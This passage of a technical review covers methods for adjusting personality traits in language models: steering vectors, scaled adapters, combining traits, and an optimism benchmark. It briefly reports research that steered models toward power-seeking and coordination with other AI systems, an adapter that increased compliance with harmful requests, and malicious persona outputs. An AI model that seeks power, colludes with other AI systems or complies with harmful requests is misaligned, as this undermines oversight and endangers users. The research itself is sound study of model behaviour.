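The symbol ∝ means the results still need to be scaled so that they add up to 1. At α = 0 the instruction has no effect, and at α = 1 the model follows it as usual. Suppose the candidates after "Your bakery will probably" are "survive" and "struggle", each with a probability of 50 percent, and an instruction to be optimistic raises "survive" to 80 percent. Its odds are then 4 to 1. At α = 0.5 the odds are √4, or 2 to 1, which gives "survive" a probability of 67 percent. At α = 2 the odds are 4², or 16 to 1, which gives 94 percent.

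This calculation, known as classifier-free guidance, requires running the model twice for every token. *DIAL* therefore trains a small network to imitate the result by editing the activations in one layer. The network takes the instruction as text, so it can handle traits that were not in its training data. In one test, the model ran at 96 to 99 percent of its normal speed.

They tested it on the seven traits that Jin and colleagues used, after excluding those traits from training. The average persona score rose with α in all six models. In Gemma 2 9B, it was 12.0 without steering, 76.4 at α = 1 and 91.4 at α = 2, close to the 92.5 that an ordinary prompt produced. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reached only 53.6 at α = 2, compared with 91.9 for a prompt. High levels could also make the text less coherent. In Ministral 8B, coherence was 44.7 at α = 2, compared with 78.2 for a prompt.

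The network also copies the calculation imperfectly. At α = 1 its persona scores should match those from guidance, but they were 13.7 points lower in Qwen2.5 7B and 53.7 points lower in Llama. Even if the copy were perfect, α would not be a trait score, because it measures how strongly the model follows an instruction, and the instruction's effect varies between models and traits. *DIAL* gives ordered levels for a new trait without any measurements, but a researcher who wants a sycophancy score of 40 still has to measure which level produces it.

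## Changing a trait through the weights

Developers can also train a trait into a model's weights instead of adding a vector at every token. Ordinary training produces one new model with a fixed amount of the trait. An adapter keeps the weight changes separate from the model, so anyone who has them can adjust the amount by multiplying them by a chosen number before adding them to the model.

### From one training run to a range of settings

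Much of a model's computation consists of multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights, or matrices. If **W** is one of these matrices, an adapter supplies a change Δ**W**, and a scale *s* determines how much of the change to apply:

**W**′ = **W** + *s*Δ**W**

A scale of 0 gives the original model and a scale of 1 gives the model as trained. Values in between apply part of the change, values above 1 exaggerate it, and negative values subtract it.

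Training every number in Δ**W** would take a lot of computing resources, so a low-rank adapter (LoRA) builds it from two thin matrices, Δ**W** = **BA**. The rank is the number of columns in **B** and of rows in **A**. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, training the full change involves about 16.8 million numbers, compared with 524,288 for a rank-64 adapter and 8,192 for a rank-1 adapter.

As a small example, suppose the rows of **W** are (2, 1) and (0, 1), and a rank-1 adapter consists of the column **B** = (1, 2) and the row **A** = (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying each number in **B** by each number in **A** gives a Δ**W** with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −1). For the input (3, 1), **W** produces (7, 1) and Δ**W** produces (1, 2), so the scale has the following effect:

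| Scale | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | (6, −1) | (7, 1) | (7.5, 2) | (8, 3) | (9, 5) |

For the input (1, 1), Δ**W** produces (0, 0), so the adapter has no effect at any scale. A rank-1 adapter always pushes a matrix's output along the same line, here (1, 2), much as a steering vector does. But how far it pushes depends on the input, as in the trained steering of Heyman and Vandeputte.

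The output of a single matrix changes in exact proportion to the scale. The output of a whole model doesn't, because the activations pass through many matrices with nonlinear steps between them. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, approximate an activation **h** in the adapted model as

**h**(*s*) ≈ **h**(0) + *s* × (rate of change of **h** at *s* = 0)

At small scales, an adapter acts almost like an added vector. The derived limit on the error of this approximation grows with the square of the scale, *s*², so doubling the scale can quadruple the error.

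### Subtracting one model from another

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, trained ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 dialogues each, with one copy for the high end and one for the low end of each Big Five trait. They subtracted the original weights from those of each copy to get ten sets of weight changes, then added these back to the original at 20 scales from 0.1 to 2.

The model then answered a Big Five questionnaire in interview form, and a GPT model scored its answers from 1 to 5. The trait score correlated with the scale at above 0.9, and the trait kept growing at scales above 1. With the low-agreeableness change at a scale of 1, the model wrote that it only cared about people who could help it achieve its goals. At a scale of 2, it wrote "you're just a pawn in my game."

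Negative scales worked less well. The table compares adding each change with subtracting it, both at full strength:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Add the "high" change | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| Add the "low" change | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
| Subtract the "high" change | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
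| Subtract the "low" change | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

Subtracting a "high" change lowered the trait, as expected. Subtracting a "low" change should have raised it. Sun and colleagues write that it did, but in their figures all five scores are below the original model's.

Their explanation of a related problem may account for this. All ten changes pointed partly in the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.3, probably because all ten copies had learned to chat in the style of the dialogues. Subtracting any of the changes also removed some of this ability, and the model began to give answers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings." A model that gives such answers would probably score low on most traits.

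Even with positive scales, a high correlation doesn't mean that a user can get the particular level they request. *Fusian* tests the same method on Qwen3-14B, with target scores from 0 to 100 on Myers-Briggs traits. The measured scores missed their targets by 11.4 points on average and correlated with them at only 0.62. For "intuition", the correlation was −0.15.

The alternative in *Fusian* is to save a copy of the adapter after every training step, while the trait is still growing. A small network then learns how to mix a selection of these copies for each target:

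Δ**W** = *w*₁Δ**W**₁ + *w*₂Δ**W**₂ + …, where the weights *w* add up to 1

This reduced the average error to 6.8 points and raised the correlation to 0.88. Using the saved copy with the nearest score gave an error of 10.2. But the network had trained on the questionnaire that also provided the final scores, so its error could be larger on new questions.

### Training a character

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) introduces a longer procedure for giving a model a whole character. The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones. They trained rank-64 adapters for three models with up to 8 billion parameters, first on pairs of better and worse replies and then on each model's own writing about its character.

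One experiment tested how deeply a character had taken hold. The original model gave the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model continued after the prompt "Tell me more." A classifier then predicted the intended persona from the continuation. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its score for Llama was 0.95 after the full procedure and 0.79 when the adapter had trained only on the reply pairs. A judge also found the trained models' replies more coherent than those of steered models in 78 to 94 percent of comparisons, depending on the model.

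The training also changed traits that the statements didn't name. Maiya and colleagues repeatedly had the models choose one of two traits to adopt, and ranked about 150 traits by how often the models chose them. The average correlation between different models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving persona, so the three models had become much more alike.

Training models to adopt a loving persona or one devoted to human flourishing lowered their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by at most 3.3 points. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell by about 7 points, so the paper's claim that character training does not degrade ability is a little too strong.

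### Ten adapters for the Big Five

*Persona Cartography* applies this procedure to single traits. Baines and colleagues trained two adapters for each Big Five trait, an amplifier and a suppressor, in four steps:

1. Describe the trait. For an amplifier, a short text in the first person states that the model is high in the trait, is not low in it, and does not vary on the other four.
2. Collect pairs of replies. A teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, writes both the reply to prefer and the reply to reject. Maiya and colleagues had taken the rejected replies from the model in training, so their pairs also differed in whatever else distinguished the two models' writing.
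3. Train the adapter on the pairs. The method, direct preference optimization, increases the quantity ln(new/old probability of the preferred reply) − ln(new/old probability of the rejected reply). If the preferred reply becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, this is ln 2 − ln 0.5, or about 1.39.
4. Train on self-reflection. The model describes its own character and holds conversations with itself, and the adapter trains on the text. In the original procedure, this took 10,000 reflections and 2,000 conversations per persona.

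All ten adapters moved their own trait in the intended direction in Llama 3.1 8B, both in a judge's ratings of free text and on a multiple-choice questionnaire. Each adapter also moved the other four traits, but less than its own. The trait mostly rose steadily with the scale. Performance deteriorated at higher scales, but less so in larger models.

Inverting an adapter roughly reversed its effect. Gemma 3 27B becomes frustrated when it fails at impossible puzzles. The neuroticism suppressor made it calmer, and multiplying the neuroticism amplifier by −1 had a similar effect. In Llama, each amplifier had a negative cosine similarity with its suppressor, whereas Sun and colleagues' weight changes for opposite traits pointed partly in the same direction. Training on pairs of replies probably explains the difference. A model that imitates dialogues learns everything they have in common, while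 a model trained to choose between two replies by the same teacher mainly learns how they differ.

The adapters had a rank of 64, but they still worked when Baines and colleagues reduced them to rank 1. One direction in each matrix can therefore carry most of a trait. This doesn't show that the trait is a single direction in the model, because an adapter changes many matrices and each has its own direction.

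The ten adapters exist for six models from three families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For the five models other than Llama 3.1 8B, the general tests covered only the questionnaire and MMLU. Almost all the evidence that the adapters change ordinary replies comes from Llama 3.1 8B. The main exception is the frustration test on Gemma.

*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), an unfinished draft, describes a partial replication on Qwen3.5-4B with the same trait descriptions. All ten adapters moved their trait in the right direction, and eight moved it more than any other trait. The table shows how much of the available room on the judge's scale each adapter used:

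| Trait | Amplifier, upward | Suppressor, downward |
|---|---|---|
| Openness (as "intellect") | 68% | 23% |
| Conscientiousness | 35% | 48% |
| Extraversion | 64% | 21% |
| Agreeableness | 60% | 36% |
| Emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) | 10% | 26% |

A scale of 1 therefore produced very different amounts of different traits, so these adapters need calibration as much as steering vectors do.

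### The control adapter

Baines and colleagues also used the same procedure to train a control adapter, with a description instructing the model not to vary on any of the Big Five traits. If the procedure itself were neutral, this adapter would have changed almost nothing.

In one test, a user wrongly objected to an answer, and the researchers measured how often Llama apologized for a mistake it hadn't made. The control adapter changed this rate almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. It also affected Gemma's frustration with impossible puzzles.

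An adapter's effect may therefore consist of a part *t* that belongs to the trait and a part *c* that comes from the training procedure. If the two simply add up, then

amplifier = *t* + *c*

suppressor = −*t* + *c*

Suppose an amplifier raises the rate of needless apologies by 30 points and its suppressor raises it by 10. Half the difference gives *t* = 10, and half the sum gives *c* = 20, so two thirds of the amplifier's effect is unrelated to the trait. Inverting the amplifier reverses both parts and lowers the rate by 30 points, whereas the suppressor raises it by 10. A researcher who tested only the amplifier, at positive and negative scales, would see the rate rise and fall smoothly and symmetrically, and could easily conclude that the amplifier changes only agreeableness.

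Baines and colleagues are unsure what causes the control adapter's effect. The instruction not to vary may be unusual enough to change a model's replies, or the cause may lie elsewhere in the procedure. The draft on Qwen points to the self-reflection step. During this step, all 134 of its adapters, each for a different adjective, acquired a common direction that accounted for about 15 percent of each adapter's squared length. Adding that direction to the original model replaced ordinary advice with lines such as "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now" and raised the share of in-character, first-person replies from 0 to 46 percent. A smaller common direction also appeared after training on the reply pairs, and an experiment to check whether any training on self-written text would do the same was still running.

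Subtracting what the adapters have in common can also remove their traits. Baines and colleagues found a component that separated the original model from all ten adapters, and when they shifted the adapters along it, the adapters lost their traits.

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, had more success with a trained control. They trained one adapter on advice and stories that followed Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and another on similar texts based on a handbook about careful work. The second adapter also changed the model's behavior, making it more compliant with both harmless and harmful requests. Subtracting it from the first about doubled the gain in resistance to manipulation over several messages, from roughly 15 to 30 percentage points. But the higher score alone doesn't show that the result isolates the constitution's effect more cleanly. Because the control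 adapter weakened the model's defenses, subtracting it should strengthen them even if the two adapters have nothing in common.

Part of the effect is specific to the trait, despite the control results. For 100 further adapters in the draft on Qwen, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected replies in half of the pairs. These scrambled adapters formed no groups, while the real ones fell into groups that partly resembled the Big Five. But to show that an adapter controls agreeableness, researchers need to compare it with a control adapter, because a comparison with the original model counts the effects of the training procedure as part of the trait.

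### Choosing between weights and activations

Adapters take more data and computation to make than trait vectors. A mean-difference vector takes about 2,000 replies and no training, while the self-reflection step alone uses 12,000 texts. The hardware requirements can still be modest. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) trained each adapter on 900 examples, and the whole set of models took a few hours on a single data-center GPU. Adapters may not always be necessary, since *PERSONA* reports that vectors matched fine-tuning without any training.

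Kunda and colleagues compared the two approaches on three stylistic habits: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They also converted the adapters into vectors by averaging the rate of change in the activations over many prompts. Across three models, with habits requested singly or together, the adapters produced the intended habit 78.2 percent of the time, the converted vectors 42.6 percent, and ordinary mean-difference vectors 27.4 percent. The adapters had an advantage because they acted in every layer, while the vectors acted in only one.

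Both kinds of change are easy to undo. Removing an adapter restores the original model, and the adapter's scale can be changed between replies or during a conversation. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that a provider could raise the scale when a conversation looks suspicious, without ending it. They also point out that a trained adapter has a natural reference point, which is the scale of 1 used in training. A mean-difference vector has no such reference point, so they had to search for the best strength for theirs, which was 0.3.

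Someone who can only type into a commercial chatbot can't use either method, because both require an open model or the cooperation of the company that runs it. Adapters are still fairly portable. Maiya and colleagues published theirs, so other people can use them without doing any training themselves. The changes that Sun and colleagues computed from English dialogues also worked in a Korean version of Llama, where the change for high extraversion raised the score from 3.15 to 4.44.

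It is less clear how well these methods work in the largest models. The trait adapters described here are for models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Lambert notes that the leading companies' work on character training was still largely unpublished in mid-2026.

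## Setting several traits at once

A useful character usually requires setting more than one trait. The baker might want replies that are warm but free of flattery, which means raising one trait and lowering another. If traits were independent, a researcher could calibrate each one separately and then combine them, so five traits with four levels each would need 20 calibrated settings. If every trait affects the others, the researcher may have to check up to 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations.

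### How two vectors interfere

Suppose the vector for warmth is (1, 0) and the vector for sycophancy is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Suppose also that the amount of each trait depends on how far the activation moves along its vector. Adding the warmth vector then moves the activation 1 unit along warmth and 0.6 units along sycophancy, so making the model warmer also makes it more sycophantic.

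To get warmth without flattery, a researcher might add the first vector and subtract the second:

(1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8)

This moves the activation only 0.4 units toward warmth and 0.4 units away from sycophancy, because each vector cancels part of the other's effect.

Orthogonalization removes the overlap by subtracting from the second vector the part that lies along the first:

(0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

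Scaled back to a length of 1, the new vector is (0, 1), and subtracting it leaves warmth alone. But the part that was removed, (0.6, 0), represented whatever sycophantic replies have in common with warm ones, perhaps praise and a friendly tone. The new vector stands for a narrower trait, such as giving in to a user who is wrong. Subtracting it therefore does less to reduce sycophancy as originally defined:

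| Method | Movement | Along warmth | Along original sycophancy | Length of movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the original vector | (0.4, −0.8) | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.89 |
| Subtract the orthogonalized vector | (1, −1) | +1 | −0.2 | 1.41 |
| Solve for both requests | (1, −2) | +1 | −1 | 2.24 |

The last row meets both requested settings in full, but it moves the activation two and a half times as far as the first row does, which makes broken text more likely.

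Setting several traits at once limits how strong each can be, even when their vectors are perpendicular. The sum of *n* perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of √*n*, so four traits at full strength move the activation twice as far as one. If the text breaks down at a certain distance, each of the four can have only half the strength a single trait could have.

### What happens when researchers combine pairs

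Zeng and colleagues tested every pair of their 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, 171 pairs in all. They added both vectors at layer 20, each at the maximum strength of 2.5, and compared each trait's score with the highest score it reached when steered alone. They sorted the pairs into three groups:

- A pair is constructive if both traits score at least 50 and neither loses more than 20 points.
- A pair is dominant if one trait scores at least 50 while the other loses more than 20 points.
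- A pair is destructive if both traits lose more than 20 points.

The results depended on whether the traits were natural (shown by default) or steerable:

| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 | 48 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 | 120 |
| All pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 | 171 |

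None of the 40 failures involved a natural trait, though about 12 would have if the failures had been spread evenly across the pairs. However, only three of the 19 traits are natural in this model, so all 51 pairs with a natural trait involve the same three. A trait the model shows without any help also has an advantage in a test of whether it survives.

The vectors that failed together were, if anything, more alike than those in other pairs, so opposed directions don't explain the failures. Their average cosine similarity was 0.24 in destructive pairs, compared with 0.13 in constructive pairs and −0.02 in dominant pairs. Evil failed with both anger and sarcasm, though neither trait conflicts much with it. Adding two strong vectors that point in similar directions may change the activation too much and damage the text. Zeng and colleagues tested each pair only once, in one layer and at maximum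 strength, so many of the failed pairs might work at lower strengths.

Results from *PERSONA* support that possibility. The researchers computed ten vectors for Qwen2.5 7B, one for each end of each Big Five dimension, and treated them as quantities that can be scaled, added and subtracted. In one test they added the vectors for "inventive" and "nervous", each with a coefficient of 1, and also scored carelessness, which they had not requested:

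| Vectors added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

Each requested trait scored almost as high in combination as it did alone. The side effects also added up. Carelessness rose by 0.7 points with the first vector, 7.7 with the second and 8.4 with both.

*PERSONA* calls its vectors "approximately orthogonal", but some overlap heavily. The cosine similarity is 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable", 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless", and 0.60 between "nervous" and "careless". Steering one trait can shift the other less than these similarities suggest. With a coefficient of 2, the "nervous" vector raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, or 18 percent as much.

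To test independence more directly, the researchers kept the "outgoing" vector at a coefficient of 1 and varied the "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2. The score for compassion rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while the score for being outgoing stayed between 84.2 and 86.1. Four neighboring layers gave similar results. This is good evidence that these two traits can be adjusted independently, but the test covers only one of the 40 pairs that the ten vectors form across different dimensions.

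The same paper describes a way to combine vectors automatically. Before each reply, the model predicts how far each Big Five trait should move to suit the situation, and the system adds the corresponding vectors. For instance, a food truck owner with a growing line of customers should sound overwhelmed. Across 800 scenarios, a judge preferred the steered replies to ordinary ones in 73 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the model. The steered replies suited the characters better, but the comparison doesn't measure whether each trait reached the predicted level.

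### Training each direction with the others switched on

Researchers normally compute a trait vector from ordinary activations. When they steer several traits in successive layers, the later vectors act on activations that the earlier ones have already shifted. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* introduces a method called sequential adaptive steering to deal with this:

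1. Fit a direction for the first trait, using a classifier that separates texts high in the trait from texts low in it.
2. Run the texts for the second trait through the model, adding the first vector at random strengths to some of them.
3. Fit the second direction to the shifted and unshifted activations together.
4. Repeat for each further trait, with all the earlier vectors in use.

The second direction has to separate high from low levels of its trait regardless of how strongly the first vector is applied. It therefore tends to overlap little with the first vector's direction, and the cosine similarities between the trained vectors fell sharply.

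The researchers tried to make Llama 3 8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at the same time. GPT-4 scored each trait from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and a large increase often means the text is becoming incoherent.

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
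| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequential adaptive steering | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| The same, in random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Training the vectors in sequence and choosing the right layers both made a large difference. Orthogonalizing separately trained vectors didn't help. At a strength of 1, the orthogonalized vectors gave a perplexity of 17.15 and the original ones 17.10. At 1.5, both exceeded 83, while the sequentially trained vectors stayed at 18.65. Removing the overlap between two vectors evidently doesn't adapt the second to activations that the first has shifted.

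The trained vectors can be reused in other combinations. A "pessimistic" profile built from Big Five traits raised neuroticism from 2.62 to 3.25 and lowered conscientiousness from 4.33 to 3.56 and openness from 4.40 to 3.50. Extraversion didn't change, and agreeableness fell by only 0.11. The test didn't check whether the model's forecasts became more pessimistic.

All these scores come from answers to questionnaire statements, each under 15 words, so they are weak evidence about longer replies. Adding a new trait also requires retraining every direction that comes after it in the order, and the safe strength for each trait falls as more traits are active.

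### Setting a position instead of adding a push

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose moving each activation to a chosen position, whereas ordinary steering pushes every activation by the same amount. On their scale, −1 is the average position of examples without the trait and +1 is the average for examples with it. In practice, they adjust the ends of the scale to mark the range over which the trait score rises.

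With two overlapping traits, setting the second position would partly undo the first. Ogasawara and colleagues therefore express the activation as a combination of the two vectors and set both amounts together. With the vectors from the earlier example,

(1.6, 0.8) = 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8)

so this activation contains one unit of each vector. The method replaces these two amounts with the requested ones and leaves the rest of the activation alone. The result doesn't depend on the order of the traits. The vectors are perpendicular only in the new coordinates, however. In the activations that later layers receive, raising the second amount by 1 still moves the activation 0.6 units along the first vector.

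Their main example is a therapy chatbot that should be warm but not sycophantic. They gave the model pairs of answers and recorded how often it preferred the sycophantic one or, on separate questions, the warm one:

| Steering | Preferred sycophantic answer | Preferred warm answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, by ordinary addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
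| Both, by the new method | 51.5% | 43.0% |

The new method recovered 13 points of warmth without making the model more sycophantic. But a model steered to be warmer still ended up much less warm than without steering.

The side effects were also uneven, since lowering sycophancy reduced warmth by 35 points while raising warmth hardly affected sycophancy. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference by itself, but the warmth vector was weak, so its side effects would be small too. Ogasawara and colleagues note that almost none of their examples were both warm and free of sycophancy. They suspect that some examples meant to show only one trait showed both.

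They also tested five pairs of more alarming tendencies, such as seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems, in Llama 2 7B. The vectors in these pairs had cosine similarities of 0.62 to 0.87. The new method reduced the second trait's influence on the first by about 45 percent and roughly doubled the range of scores the first trait could reach. Results were mixed in the newer Qwen3 8B, where the average range grew from 0.54 to 0.69 when the second trait was turned down but shrank from 0.62 to 0.38 when it was turned up.

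### More than two traits

Most of these tests combine two or three traits. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, combined up to four, drawn from 36 preferences about writing style, such as emojis, rhyme and short sentences. They compared four methods:

- orthogonalizing the vectors and adding them up
- applying each vector in a different layer
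- averaging the vectors after giving each its own coefficient
- scaling the vectors to the same length, averaging them and applying one coefficient

With every method, the traits became much weaker as the number of vectors grew. Stronger steering restored some of the style but made the text less coherent, and the best compromise had to be found again for each setting. Conflicts between the preferences probably didn't cause the weakening, because the preferences came in sets designed to go together. Averaging four vectors reduces each to a quarter of its strength, but orthogonalizing the vectors or applying them at separate layers didn't solve the problem either.

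Combining adapters raises the same difficulty in the weights. The paper on personality sliders averaged three adapters, for high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. Extraversion fell by 0.12 points instead of rising, agreeableness fell by 0.22, and conscientiousness, which none of the adapters targeted, fell by 1.11. The researchers suggest that conflicting weight changes cancelled out. Averaging also reduces each adapter to a third of its strength, so the test is weaker evidence about adapters added at full strength.

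Baines and colleagues combined their Big Five adapters by adding them, and found that the model's abilities suffered beyond a combined scale of about 2. If the scales add up, two adapters at their trained strength, a scale of 1 each, already reach that limit, and five adapters could have a scale of only 0.4 each.

### Whether a model's traits are independent

The angle between two trait vectors isn't enough to determine whether the traits can be adjusted independently, partly because the angle depends on whether researchers compute the vectors by regression or by subtracting averages. Perpendicular vectors can also affect the same behavior, since the model's later layers process them together.

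Human traits are correlated too, but the correlations don't rule out unusual combinations. People high in neuroticism tend to be somewhat less conscientious, for example, but plenty of anxious people are careful. For an adjustable model, the practical test is whether one trait can change while the other stays the same.

By that test, being outgoing and being compassionate are close to independent in Qwen2.5 7B, at least at moderate strengths. Warmth and sycophancy are not independent in the model that Ogasawara and colleagues steered, even with a method designed to separate them. Researchers therefore have to show independence for each pair of traits, in each model and at the strengths they intend to use. Even if they have calibrated two traits separately, they still need to score both again when using them together.

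## Optimism: tone, probability judgements and choices

Optimism in a language model can refer to its tone, its probability estimates or its choices, which may not change together. Most experiments measure them separately, using judges' scores for tone, direct questions for probabilities, and gambles or investments for choices.

### Tone

Two steering studies report results for optimism, and both define it broadly. The description Jin and colleagues give their control includes "cheerful confidence, and the heartfelt belief that things will turn out well." Zeng and colleagues include positive framing and playing down risks. In one test question, they ask the model what it thinks about the future of artificial intelligence. A reply could score highly for its enthusiasm, its predictions or both. But the question doesn't call for a number, so the score probably depends mostly on how hopeful the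 reply sounds.

Of the four levels that Jin and colleagues requested (20, 40, 60 and 80), their control could reach only one for optimism in each model:

| Model | Reachable request | Score on new questions | Highest coherent score with any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80 | 81.1 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80 | 87.3 | 99.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60 | 71.1 | 98.2 |

Most of the missing levels were below the models' normal scores, which the control couldn't lower. Llama and Qwen could reach 80 but not 60, so their normal scores on the calibration questions must have been between 60 and 80. Gemma's was between 40 and 60. Gemma also couldn't reach 80, but that was a limit of this control, because a version of the flow trained on general concepts instead of personas took all three models above 98 while the text stayed coherent.

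Optimism is also high by default in gpt-oss-20b. The model scored 76.0 without steering in Zeng and colleagues' tests, so steering could raise the score by at most 24 points. The small gain of 10.3 points therefore doesn't mean that the trait is hard to control.

There is far more room to lower optimism from the default than to raise it, but neither study systematically tested lowering it. The closest evidence is about emotional tone. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes a vector computed from good news in three models with at most 3 billion parameters. Subtracting this vector from the activations on 50 neutral prompts made the tone more negative on 70 to 84 percent of them, depending on the model. A gloomier tone therefore seems achievable, though a gloomy reply doesn't necessarily predict that anything will go wrong.

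### Estimates of success and failure

To find out whether models' probability estimates lean toward good outcomes, Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios about everyday life, study, business, projects, health habits and public policy. In one, the owner of a neighborhood clothing store is thinking about selling online. The owner has basic computer skills but has never run an online store, and a few regular customers have asked about ordering online. The model estimates the chance that the online channel becomes profitable, from 0 to 100. In a separate query, it estimates the chance that it doesn't. Cho and Koshiyama asked each question five to ten times and combined the two answers into a score called Skew:

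Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

They label a model optimistic if its average Skew is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. By this measure, 14 of 16 models were optimistic, with averages from +4.2 (Google's Gemini Pro 3.1) to +16.6 (Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash). The two pessimistic models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1.

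Skew is quite stable. Sonnet's score stayed between −7.7 and −9.1 in six languages. In the two models tested, the score changed by less than 2 points when the scenario was about "you" or a friend instead of a stranger, which suggests that the models weren't simply flattering the user. When a scenario stated the probability outright, every model repeated it, and Skew was zero. Skew evidently measures a real tendency in models' answers when they have to estimate a probability themselves.

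It is less clear that the habit is optimism. The formula can be rearranged as

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

The score depends only on the sum of the two estimates, and optimism should show in the difference between them. Four invented forecasters illustrate the problem:

| Forecaster | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful and consistent | 70 | 30 | 0 | None |
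| Gloomy and consistent | 30 | 70 | 0 | None |
| Expects success | 70 | 15 | −15 | Pessimistic |
| Expects failure | 40 | 75 | +15 | Optimistic |

A hopeful forecaster and a gloomy one get the same score if each one's estimates of success and failure add up to 100, and raising the estimate of failure makes a forecaster look more optimistic. The figures of 70 and 15 come from the paper's opening example of a distorted judgment, which is about a startup. In one actual pair of answers, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72 percent chance of passing an exam and a 20 percent chance of failing it, which counts as pessimistic, with a Skew of −8.

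Meyer and colleagues' method for questionnaires separates the two quantities. On a scale with a midpoint of 50, their measure of response bias is exactly half of Skew. Their measure of the trait uses the difference instead:

balanced estimate = 50 + (P(success) − P(failure))/2

For the exam, this gives 50 + (72 − 20)/2 = 76, so the model was fairly confident that the student would pass.

Cho and Koshiyama partly address the problem by splitting Skew into two components, the distance of each average estimate from 50. In their terms, classical optimism means putting success above 50 and failure below it, and pessimism means the reverse. They report the components for six models, from a smaller run of the test. The table adds 50 back to each component and includes the balanced estimate that follows from them:

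| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Balanced estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

None of the six models fits the paper's definition of classical optimism. Haiku and Gemini Pro, both labeled optimistic, fit its definition of pessimism. Sonnet, labeled pessimistic, has a slightly higher balanced estimate than either of them. The balanced estimates span only 5 points, compared with almost 21 for Skew, so these models differ much more in whether they give high or low numbers than in how hopeful they are.

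The paper acknowledges part of this, noting that GPT-5.4 mini inflates both estimates instead of leaning toward good outcomes, but its main results still call the model optimistic. The split also treats 50 as neutral, which it may not be. If ventures like those in the scenarios succeed 60 percent of the time, a model that estimates 55 percent is too pessimistic. The scenarios are invented and have no outcomes, so the benchmark can't show whether any model is too optimistic.

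The main result is therefore that 14 models gave estimates that add up to more than 100 on average, and two Claude models gave estimates that add up to less. This still matters to anyone who relies on the numbers, because with a Skew of +10, asking for the chance of success gives a figure 10 points higher than asking for the chance of failure and subtracting it from 100. The baker could get 60 percent or 50 percent depending on the wording of the question, and those figures lead to opposite decisions about the lease.

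### Training, warnings and other ratings

The same correction applies to the paper's other findings. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 chat models with their pretrained versions. Skew fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five Qwen models and rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four Llama models. They conclude that post-training sets the direction of the bias. They suggest this is because Llama's training put more weight on helpfulness and Qwen's put more on truthfulness, but they did not test this explanation.

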